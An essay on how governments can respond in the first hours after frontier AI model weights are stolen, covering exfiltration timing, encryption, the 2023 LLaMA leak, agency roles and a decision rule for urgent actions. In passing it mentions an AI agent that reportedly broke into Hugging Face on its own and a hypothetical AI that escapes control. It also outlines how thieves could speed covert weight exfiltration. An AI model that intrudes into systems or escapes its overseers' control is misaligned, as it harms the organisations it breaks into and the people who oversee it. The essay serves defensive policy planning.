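# What government can still achieve in the hours after frontier model weights are stolen

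## What is taken when model weights are stolen

In its working form, an AI model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which software repeatedly feeds the model text and other data, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. When a user types a question, a program uses the weights to compute an answer, a step called inference. The program can do nothing useful without the weights. Anyone who obtains them and has suitable computers can run the model.

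A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The company that owns one usually keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents and sells access through a website or programming interface, so customers send questions and get answers but never receive the weights file. A thief copies that file out of the company's systems, which security specialists call exfiltration. Because the original stays in place, the company may not notice the theft for some time.

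### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known study of the problem, draws on interviews by the American policy research organisation with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and took thousands of years of processor time, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Those sums exclude most of the spending on staff and infrastructure. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are from 2024, when training costs were already rising fast, but the gap is wide enough that small changes in the numbers would not close it.

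Copying the weights costs even less. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the weights as a single computer file and access to them as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, or about 13 minutes at ten. RAND says the size helps defenders because a transfer that large is easier to spot or block than that of a stolen password. It suggests physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world.

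"Functionally equivalent" is slightly too strong, because RAND notes that a thief needs two more things to run the model. The first is computing power for inference. A model of a terabyte or more does not fit in the memory of one AI chip, so the thief needs servers that link several chips and serving software that splits the work between them. The second is the architecture, the layout that determines how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can carry it out in their head, many employees need to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

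Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, was a little more cautious about that inference in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that the weights do not always reveal the whole architecture and that the thief also needs some skill in machine learning, but he called these obstacles "fairly small potatoes" next to training a model from scratch. That seems right for a government or a large company, but less so for a small criminal group, which could steal several terabytes of weights and have no good way to run them.

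A thief who gets the model running also escapes the company's controls. The company cannot monitor the thief's requests for danger, because they do not pass through its servers. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much either, since the thief can undo it with further training.

When Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation arrives, Nevo said it depends on what the thief wants. In a race between countries, a stolen model does lose value over time, though it might still save the thief years. If the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, newer models don't reduce that risk, because the stolen one is still just as capable.

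### Losses that resemble weight theft

News reports often use "model theft" for events in which nobody took the weights. The most common is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers and so copies some of its abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Defense One (2026) reported. In September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

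Distillation is slow and produces an inferior copy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. Distillation also requires a continuing supply of answers from the victim's model, which the victim can reduce by closing accounts. A weight thief needs nothing more from the victim once the transfer ends. The US government has begun to respond to distillation with warnings and proposed legislation, but these offer little guidance on what to do in the first hours after a weight theft.

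Research secrets are a separate target from model weights. Early in 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology and took details of how the company designed its systems. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) says the company told its staff and board but did not tell the public. Such secrets can help a rival train its own model, or help a thief run weights stolen separately, but they do not by themselves provide a working model.

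Unauthorised use of a model is the last kind of incident that can be mistaken for weight theft. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to it the same day. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. Two weeks later they reportedly still had access, though they had not used it for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond a vendor's environment. This differs from weight theft because the model was still running on computers where someone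 could cut off the group's access.

### Who would steal weights

Governments worry most about theft by a state intelligence service. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a very powerful model from an American developer. The obvious aim of such a theft is to catch up. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage.

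Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave a congressional commission a more mixed picture of China, the country most often suspected of such theft. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) argues that Chinese companies compete mainly on reach, with cheap and freely available models that are good enough for many uses, and that Beijing distrusts foreign AI because its makers could hide triggers in it. Both points weaken the motive to steal, but Lohn thinks the motive is growing. The best models now give an advantage in cyber operations, and when a company withholds one, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a foreign government cannot find out what it does without stealing it. A shortage of computing power would not necessarily stop China, since Chinese companies have smuggled in export-controlled AI chips worth billions of dollars.

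States can also be patient. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the attackers hid a backdoor in routine software updates that went to 18,000 organisations, then picked about 200 of them for closer attention. Their malware waited about two weeks before contacting its controllers. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary defences might take five years to build.

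Criminal groups want money, so they are more likely to demand a ransom for the weights or sell them than to build a national AI programme on them. Some have considerable technical ability. The hacking group Lapsus$ robbed Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes, Tom's Hardware reported. The stolen files contained job candidates' personal information and data from AI companies rather than weights, but a frontier model might be about as large. Copies could also be harder to contain after a criminal theft than after a state's, because a seller has reasons to find several buyers, while a spy service has reasons to keep a stolen model to itself.

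An insider may not need to break in. Nevo gives the example of a company that lets 50 employees read the weights and whose chief executive is 98% sure that each one is honest. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. The 98% figure is illustrative, not measured, and the calculation assumes that each person's choice is independent of the others'. Even so, risk climbs quickly with the number of people who have access. Insiders act for money, under threat or out of conviction, and some work for one of the other two kinds of thief.

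These categories may already be incomplete. In July 2026, an AI agent from a frontier laboratory, acting autonomously, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its co-founder said in remarks quoted by DW.

### The public record

No confirmed case of an intruder stealing a frontier model's weights had become public by early December 2026.

RAND identifies two leading models whose weights leaked permanently, though it treats one of the two as arguable. They are Meta's language model, in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company, and somebody passed them on. These leaks were quite different from an intruder stealing a closely held file, but they were just as permanent.

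In October 2026, Cathedral, a months-old security startup, said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said that nobody had reached source code or weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), summarising the Washington Post's account, reports that Anthropic told the newspaper the agents had first spent days trying and failing to get through its own software.

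The same month, Tangermann reported the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI in San Francisco. The suspect was not accused of taking weights.

The lack of a publicly confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI did not announce its 2023 breach, and the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for more than a year. A state that stole weights and ran them quietly on its own machines would leave the public little to find. Semafor reported in June 2026 that White House officials were concerned that a China-linked group might have gained access to Mythos, according to AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos*. The White House has not confirmed the report, and the concern was that the group could use the model, not that it had the weights.

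### Who acts after a theft

No single organisation would handle the response. In the United States, six would probably matter in the first hours:

- The victim firm knows its own systems best. It can shut off access, work out what left, and decide whom to call.
- Its cloud provider often owns the machines that hold the weights. It can cut connections and may have traffic records that the firm lacks.
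- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates the theft as a crime and can seek court orders for accounts and servers.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies defend their networks and warns other likely targets. Lohn described it in April 2026 as short of staff after layoffs and unsettled at the top.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects intelligence on foreign hackers, and it has two centres that exchange threat information with companies.
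- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models and could advise on what the stolen one can do.

A June 2026 presidential memorandum also directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

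These organisations have different powers and reasons to hurry. The firm wants the intruder out, the FBI may want to preserve the intruder's traces, and the NSA may want to hide what it knows from the thief. They cannot do everything on the first night, so they need to identify which actions must start within hours.

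## Whether a copied model can still be contained

Speed matters only if there is still something to save. A common argument holds that after a weight theft there is not:

1. The copy is outside the owner's reach.
2. The thief can duplicate it at almost no cost.
3. Nobody can verify that every duplicate is gone.
4. So nobody can undo the theft.

The conclusion is mostly right, but it does not imply that a government has nothing useful left to do, although people tend to read it that way.

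### An emergency plan that stops at the theft

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, comes close to the stronger reading. It works through three emergencies: an AI system that escapes control, a theft of weights, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. In the theft scenario, an American developer has built a very powerful model and wants to pause for at least a few months because its safeguards are not ready. US intelligence has seen signs that foreign states know about the model and may try to steal it. One of them succeeds, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The paper warns that this could lead to catastrophe if the thief loses control of the new models, or if it keeps control and uses them to attack other countries.

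Nearly all of the scenario's recommendations apply before the theft. It has a section on detection and one on prevention, but none on response. It recommends that intelligence agencies look for a foreign state's intention to steal, because detecting a theft afterwards is easier but "less useful". Its preventive measures include locking down the data centre, negotiating with the suspected attacker, disrupting the attacker's hacking operations in advance, and moving the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory. It argues that most preparation should be preventive because the weights "cannot be 'unreleased'", few options remain after a theft, and the government may need to coordinate with everyone who holds the weights.

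For the scenario in which a system escapes control, Wasil's team lists steps for the first 48 hours: halting development, securing the weights, and bringing AI and national security experts together. They leave out response steps only where the weights have already spread, including in the biological weapons scenario.

This is reasonable advice on where to spend a preparedness budget, but it is much less help to an official responding on the night of the theft. The authors recommend formal plans for specific emergencies, with flowcharts and contact details for AI companies and computing providers, but they do not suggest what a flowchart for stolen weights should contain. Their scenario also moves straight from a successful theft to the thief using the model, which assumes that the thief has the whole file, can read it, and has computers to run it on. A real thief might still lack any of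 these on the first night.

### How well the premises hold up

Copying a model costs almost nothing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of whether governments could still restrain AI development, puts the size of the best openly available models at about 1 terabyte. An ordinary hard disk can hold that much.

A government would also struggle to verify that stolen weights had been deleted. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, even for a developer that wants to prove to a rival state that it has deleted its own model. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and saves many intermediate versions. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole process would not prove that every copy was gone, because somebody might have extracted the weights from the hardware without leaving an entry. A government chasing a thief would have far less information than that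 developer.

But how much proof is enough depends on the purpose. Barnett asks what would satisfy rival states under an international agreement, which is a very demanding standard. Suppose police find an employee at home with a disk two hours after the copying. They cannot prove that no second disk exists, but they can check what the employee's computers did in those two hours and may end up fairly confident that none does. Barnett similarly allows that when only a limited group has the weights, the authorities might be able to stop further spread, though they would find it extremely hard to confirm that they had.

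The premise that the copy is out of reach is the weakest, at least in the first hours. The owner's passwords and filters no longer protect the copy, but it may still be somewhere a government can use powers the owner lacks. Police might stop an insider at a border or seize a staging server, a computer where the thief temporarily stores stolen data before moving it elsewhere. Once the copy is on a hostile state's own computers, it is out of reach for most practical purposes.

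The theft is irreversible in the sense that nobody can ever be sure every copy has been deleted, but how much damage follows depends on what the government is trying to contain.

### Copies, access and use

"Containment" can mean any of these:

- *Containing copies* means preventing new ones, including the rest of an unfinished one.
- *Containing access* means keeping the model from people who do not yet have it.
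- *Containing use* means stopping people who have the model from running it, or limiting how much they can run.

A government can fail to contain copies of a model but still limit access to it or its use, or succeed at one of these and fail at another. If a thief takes an encrypted file without its key, the copy has escaped but nobody can use it. If a spy service steals a model and locks it away, few people have access, but the United States cannot control how they use it. Wasil's team write that weights cannot be "unreleased", which applies mainly to copies, less to access, and least to use.

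### How soon a thief could run the model

There is no public record of anyone getting a stolen frontier model to work, so any estimate of how long it would take is partly guesswork. The nearest evidence is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023. An independent researcher known online as shawwn found a fast download link and was experimenting with the model within about 30 minutes. LLaMA was easy to run, because Meta had supplied the code for running it and its largest version fitted on a single chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent.

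Getting the model to run well took longer. For several days the consensus on Twitter was that LLaMA was poor. According to shawwn, the default settings in Meta's code made the model ramble and repeat itself, and few people had the specialised knowledge to recognise the cause.

A frontier model in 2026 needs much more hardware. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a thief must link at least 25 of them to hold a 2-terabyte model, and a few more for working space. Barnett writes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A model this large needs more than a few of these chips to run, but still far fewer than 10,000.

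A state laboratory or a large technology company already has the servers needed to run a large model, and staff who do so every day. If the thief also took the architecture, such an organisation could plausibly have the model running within a day or two. Working out an unfamiliar architecture might add weeks. These are rough estimates, and a thief who had everything ready before the weights arrived would be faster. A criminal group would have to rent servers and find someone who knew how to use them, which might take days or prove impossible.

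A government could not quickly lengthen those times by denying the thief chips. Export controls limit the chips a country can buy in future but do not affect those already in its data centres. Smuggled chips may leave no financial or supply-chain records, as Barnett points out, and governments may refuse to open military sites to inspectors. There are proposals for chips that must report their location in order to work, and for data centres that can prove they run only approved models. A government would need such monitoring in place long before the theft, and Barnett regards it as still at the stage of prototypes and demonstrations.

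Denying cloud services is more promising in the first days, because a few large companies rent out much of the suitable hardware and a government can reach them by telephone. These companies could look for a new customer who suddenly wants a cluster of linked chips and uploads a file of about the right size. They could also search for the file itself, although this becomes much harder once the thief modifies the weights. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes marks that still identify a model after modification as an open research problem. These measures don't affect a thief that has its own chips, so they work better against criminals than against states.

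A shortage of chips mainly limits how much a thief can do with a stolen model, rather than whether the thief can run it. With 25 chips, a thief might run one copy. An intelligence service that wanted to search thousands of programs for security flaws, or a laboratory that wanted to speed up its own research, would need many copies at once, so scarce hardware would constrain them. It offers little protection against someone who wants help with a single terrible project and can wait for the answers.

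Delay still has some value against a state that wants to catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best openly available ones. If so, a thief that couldn't use a stolen model for three months would lose more than a quarter of the time it had gained.

### A transfer caught midway

The case for acting within hours is clearest when the transfer has not finished. Two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, takes about 4.4 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. If somebody cuts the link after two hours, the thief has only 45% of the file.

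| Speed of the outgoing link | Time to send 2 terabytes | Share gone after 2 hours | Share gone after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | all | all |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 45% | all |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 4.5% | 54% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 0.45% | 5.4% |

On the fastest link, the theft would probably be over before anyone had met to discuss it. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief would copy nearly 4% of the file every ten minutes. At 10 megabits per second, a company could investigate for a day and lose about a twentieth of the file.

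RAND suggested limiting the bandwidth out of the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" of this kind. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, rates a company's weight security by the class of attacker it can keep from completing a theft in under two months. To make copying a 2-terabyte file take that long, a company would have to hold the thief to roughly 3 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections.

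All these times assume the thief sends the file at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression could shorten a covert theft from months to days, so a defender should not count on the full 18.5 days.

A thief who has copied only 45% of a model's weights is likely to get gibberish from them. A language model passes each piece of text through a long series of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before, so the calculation breaks down when more than half the weights are missing. Most other stolen data is useful in proportion to how much the thief has, so half a customer database still exposes half the customers.

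Brown and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one, and they count any theft that the defender detects before it finishes as a failed theft. The assumption seems sound for a copy missing half the weights, but it is much shakier for one missing only the last few per cent, since further training might repair a small gap at a fraction of the original cost. A partial copy may also reveal something about the architecture.

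The company could also be wrong about how much the thief has taken. The thief may have completed other transfers before the one the company catches, or may have another way in and come back for the rest. Cutting one connection is an excellent first move, but it doesn't prove that the theft failed.

Usually only the victim firm or its cloud provider can cut the link. The government can help by warning them if an intelligence agency notices the traffic first, and by making sure that nobody at the company waits for official permission.

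### Encrypted weights without the key

Encryption turns a file into code that only someone with the right key can read. A thief who takes a properly encrypted model file and nothing else has two terabytes of unreadable data. With modern encryption, no realistic amount of computing would let them guess the key. Even if they copy the file and share it widely, the owner still controls whether the model runs.

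The company then urgently needs to find out whether the key was stolen too. It has to identify which people and systems had access to the key and shut that access down. The stolen file will still open with the old key, so the company has to re-encrypt its own copies with a new key and then destroy every copy of the old one. If it does this before the thieves obtain the old key, they should be unable to open the stolen file.

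A thief with a foothold in the company's systems may not need the decryption key, because a computer normally has to decrypt weights before it can run the model. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the decrypted weights. Some newer chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. In 2025, Dean thought leading American companies were probably relying on it, but still rated their security as low, partly because around 1,000 of their employees could work with the weights in their daily research. Specialists can also sometimes recover secrets from a chip by measuring physical effects such as its power use.

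Another approach ties a model to particular hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists this among several ways to limit proliferation, since a thief without the required hardware could not easily run leaked weights. Like encryption, it has to be in place before the theft.

### A state that keeps its copy secret

Suppose the transfer finished last week, the weights were readable, and they are now in a foreign intelligence service's data centre. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a similar scenario, and its pessimism is largely justified here. The copy is out of reach, and the state holding it probably has enough chips and engineers to run it. That state can also make backups in places no foreign inspector will ever see, so even if its government agreed to delete everything, nobody could check that it had.

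Access to a stolen model can still be limited, but this depends on the thief. A state that stole a model for advantage would lose that advantage by publishing it, so the victim and the thief may be the only organisations with the model for a long time. That could change if the state passed the weights to its own companies or an ally, or if someone stole them again. The victim would have no control over how well the thief guarded them.

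Once the model has been copied, the victim's government can still negotiate over whether the thief passes it on, tighten chip controls to limit how much the thief can run it, or consider sabotaging the thief's computers. None of these options loses most of its value if the government waits a day. The period when hours mattered has passed, and a hurried decision is more likely to do harm than one made a week later.

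### A public leak: LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers who agreed not to use it commercially. A week later, *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with others. A torrent can fail early if the first uploader goes offline before the downloaders collectively hold every piece. The LLaMA torrent survived this stage, after which a torrent no longer depends on any single computer.

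The leaker had mistakenly included the private link through which Meta had supplied the model. Facing a wait of more than 16 hours for the torrent, shawwn found the link in the partly downloaded files, downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second, and then told everyone else about the link. At that speed, a 1-terabyte model would take about 76 minutes to download.

Meta shut the link off within two hours. Around 2 a.m., shawwn copied everything to a Cloudflare storage service, and the new mirror was ready after 90 minutes' work. Giving a large model to millions of people would usually cost thousands of dollars because most storage services charge for outgoing data, but this one didn't. The announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and shawwn assumed that thousands of people had been able to download the model.

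Shutting the link within two hours was fast for any large company, but it made almost no difference because the torrent kept running and people who already had the files could copy them again.

The legal response was slower. Meta began asking websites to remove the model, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and the head of Hugging Face cautioned users against uploading it. On 20 March, two weeks after shawwn had described the mirror in an interview, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice about shawwn's repository, llama-dl, to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta said in the notice that all or most of the copies other users had made of the repository infringed its rights to the same extent. The next day, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. However, llama-dl seems to have held a script for downloading LLaMA,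 not the weights themselves, so the takedown hid directions to the weights but did not delete them.

Copyright is also awkward to use in an emergency. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the person who posted the material can file a counter notice, and the site will then restore the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court.

Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the main platforms significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. Most casual users would already be unable to run a leaked frontier model themselves, because the file is so large and running it takes dozens of chips. They would need someone else to run it and sell or give them access. A service like that needs expensive hardware and has to advertise, so it would be easier to find than a file on a disk. Governments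 would probably achieve more by targeting such services than by trying to stop downloads.

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked what the company had done to track LLaMA's spread and limit the damage, and requested copies of any takedown notices. They also warned that models like LLaMA, once public, would "always be available to bad actors".

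## How to tell an urgent action from one that can wait

An action is urgent, or time-critical, if it loses much of its value when it starts hours or days late. The senators' letter after the LLaMA leak was not urgent. It mostly asked what Meta had done, so it lost little by coming three months late. Meta's own two-hour response achieved almost nothing despite its speed.

### Three questions

An official can test an action for urgency by asking:

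1. Can it still work once the thief has a copy?
2. How fast does its value fall with delay?
3. How costly would it be to undo if it turned out to be a mistake?

The first question is whether it is already too late for an action to help. Cutting the outgoing link does little once the whole file has gone. A bill that two members of Congress proposed in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it judges capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This power would mostly fail the test, because a shutdown order could stop the model at the company that built it while the thief's copy kept running. The bill targets rogue models, as Scroxton (2026) reports in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, so this limit is not a flaw.

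Delay reduces the value of some actions faster than others. Cutting the link loses nearly all its value once the transfer ends. Securing traffic records loses value more steadily, as companies overwrite them. A sanction loses hardly any value in a week, and may even gain some if allies use the time to join in.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If a government wrongly asks a company to keep some data, the company pays for a little storage. Wrongly accusing a foreign state in public is more serious, because the government can apologise but cannot fully take the accusation back.

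An urgent action isn't necessarily the most important one. Better security for data centres and the chip supply might do more to prevent the next theft than anything officials do on the first night. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects such work to take years, so it can wait until morning. Asking a hosting company to stop deleting last week's records is a much smaller job, but it has to be done that night because the records could be gone by morning.

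An action can also be urgent to start even if it will take a long time to finish. Investigators may need months to work out who ordered a theft, but if they start a week late, the evidence may be gone. It makes sense to treat the first step of such a job as a separate action. The government can then collect evidence immediately and decide later whether to accuse anyone.

### A rule for choosing between now and later

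Delay often costs something and saves something at the same time: the action loses value, but officials have longer to discover that they are wrong. To compare the two, let V(t) be the average value of an action that begins t hours after discovery, p(t) the chance that it is mistaken, and C the cost of the mistake, in the same units as V. Acting at once is worth V(0) − p(0) × C. Acting after t hours is worth V(t) − p(t) × C. So officials should act now if

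V(0) − V(t) > [p(0) − p(t)] × C

The left side is what the delay would destroy, and the right side is what it would save in mistakes.

Here are two examples with invented numbers. One is a preservation order, a legal demand that a company keep specified data until investigators obtain authority to read it. The other is a sanction on a foreign company suspected of the theft.

| | Preservation order, three-day wait | Sanction, one-month wait |
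|---|---|---|
| Value if begun now | 100 | 100 |
| Value if begun after the wait | 12.5 | 95 |
| Lost by waiting | 87.5 | 5 |
| Chance of a mistake now | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a mistake after the wait | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cost of a mistake | 1 | 500 |
| Gained by waiting | 0.25 | 125 |

The order loses half its value every 24 hours. If it is worth 100 points now, waiting three days would lose 87.5 points and gain only 0.25, so the order should go out at once. Even half an hour of checking would be hard to justify, because it would lose about 1.4 points, while removing every chance of error would save only 0.3.

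Imposing the sanction immediately is worse than doing nothing. Its expected value is 100 − 150 = −50, because there is a 30% chance of punishing the wrong company. Waiting a month raises the expected value to 95 − 25 = 70, because the chance of error falls to 5%. The government should not wait a second month if doing so would lose another 5 in benefit but cut the chance of error only to 4.5%, which would reduce the expected harm by just 2.5.

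The rule compares only two starting times, so officials should test several, such as an hour, a day and a week. If p(t) × C exceeds V(t) at every starting time they test, the action isn't worth taking.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, mostly with forests and factories in mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict the activity, even if the decision-maker has no particular dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a tract of land that somebody can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the benefits of both uses in the second period become known only when that period begins.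 Whoever develops now is stuck with the result. Whoever waits can look first and then pick the better use. The advantage of being able to look is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. It can't be negative, because choosing after seeing the outcome is never worse on average than choosing beforehand. Economists call it quasi-option value.

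The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of an owner who can preserve a forest or farm the land. An owner who waits and then preserves the forest gets 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it turns out to be less valuable, while one who waits and then farms gets 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, an owner who waits and then chooses gets 230 on average, while one who has promised to preserve the forest forever gets 190.

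The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out the same problem for a company deciding whether to build a factory it cannot resell. If the company builds now, it gives up the chance to wait and see where prices go. In a passage the OECD quotes, they called that loss "an opportunity cost that must be included as part of the cost". The loss can be large. In simulations, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found that under ordinary assumptions a company might do best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

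Waiting has this value only because the decision-maker learns something, as Fisher stresses. In the rule above, the learning is the fall from p(0) to p(t). If officials handling a theft put off a decision until morning and nobody works on the question overnight, p stays where it was, and the delay does harm with no benefit.

Fisher also argued that his measure and Dixit and Pindyck's are equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes this and divides the Dixit–Pindyck value into a gain from learning and a gain from postponement that would exist even without uncertainty. The distinction matters for an action like the sanction that allies need time to join. Its value rises with delay even if nobody learns more about the thief, so V(t) is larger than V(0) and the left side of the rule is negative.

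A forest is an easier case than a theft because the forest is still there after the wait, whereas traffic records may be gone. The OECD chapter finds the same difficulty in climate policy, where acting may spend money a government can't recover and waiting may allow warming it can't reverse. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, similarly warns that irreversible harms can lie on all sides of a problem and that regulation can cause them. So the economics gives no general reason to wait after a theft. Whether to wait depends on which loss is harder to reverse and how much anyone will learn in the meantime.

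### When nobody knows the numbers

An obvious complaint is that officials won't have these numbers on the night, with no confirmed theft to estimate them from.

American judges have had much the same argument about preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders that courts issue before trial on incomplete evidence. To minimise the harm from mistaken decisions, Posner (1986) proposed in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a federal appeals court ruling, that a judge should grant an injunction only if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd. P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

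Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called this kind of formula an abomination. Mullenix objected to its uncertain probabilities, hidden subjectivity and "illusory objectivity", and reported that trial judges were struggling to use it.

Posner had conceded part of this in the ruling. He wrote that the factors "usually cannot be quantified" and that he offered the formula only to set them out and relate them to one another. A supplier had dropped a distributor holding a large stock of its surgical staplers. Posner called the distributor's threatened loss substantial, even though estimates of the stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million and nobody had tried to calculate how much the distributor would lose on it.

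Such rough estimates would often be good enough after a theft. Officials can divide the value that delay destroys by how much it reduces the chance of error. If a mistake would do more harm than the result, waiting is better. This threshold is 350 for the invented preservation order, or three and a half times the most the order could achieve, and 20 for the sanction. An official may not know whether the harm from a mistaken sanction would be 200 or 2,000, but waiting is better either way because both are far above 20.

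Mullenix's complaint is stronger for actions in between, such as disconnecting a server that may belong to an innocent business. If reasonable guesses fall on both sides of the break-even point, the rule doesn't settle whether to act, and writing "0.30" beside a hunch only hides that. I expect a fair number of real decisions to be like this.

### Officials who want the power

More worrying, whoever supplies the numbers may want a particular answer. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make emergency powers normal before any actual emergency. Emergency language is already spreading. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a pause in advanced AI, has declared AI a national emergency, although only the president has the power to do so (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

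The legal scholar Stephen Holmes made a related criticism of the "war on terror". In a passage quoted by NYU Law, he wrote that the Bush administration gained the flexibility "to shoot first and aim afterward" by dismantling checks and balances, and that it acted on disinformation that ordinary procedures might have corrected.

The rule gives some protection against exaggeration, because it depends on how much value a delay would destroy and not only on how much is at stake. Suppose an official exaggerates the value of the invented sanction tenfold. A month's delay now appears to lose 50 instead of 5, still well short of 125. To make haste look sensible, the official would have to exaggerate the value more than 25-fold, claim that it falls much faster, or lower the estimated harm from a mistake from 500 to below 20. Other people can challenge such claims by asking, for example, exactly what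 will be lost by Friday.

Someone who doesn't stand to gain power from the action should estimate the cost of taking it by mistake. The official should record the estimates, because a court or congressional committee will need to see them to compare them with what happened. That comparison would also help catch officials who overstate the cost and let evidence disappear, which they have a reason to do if they fear being blamed for a false alarm.

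### Sorting actions in advance

Much of this work can happen before a theft, when there is time to argue about the estimates and nobody yet knows who will benefit from them.

*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) opens with two nurses hurrying to give Holmes's daughter blood after a serious fall. Despite the rush, they followed a set procedure for checking the blood. Holmes argues that such rules can make an emergency response more effective, though he accepts that they get in the way when people follow them slavishly.

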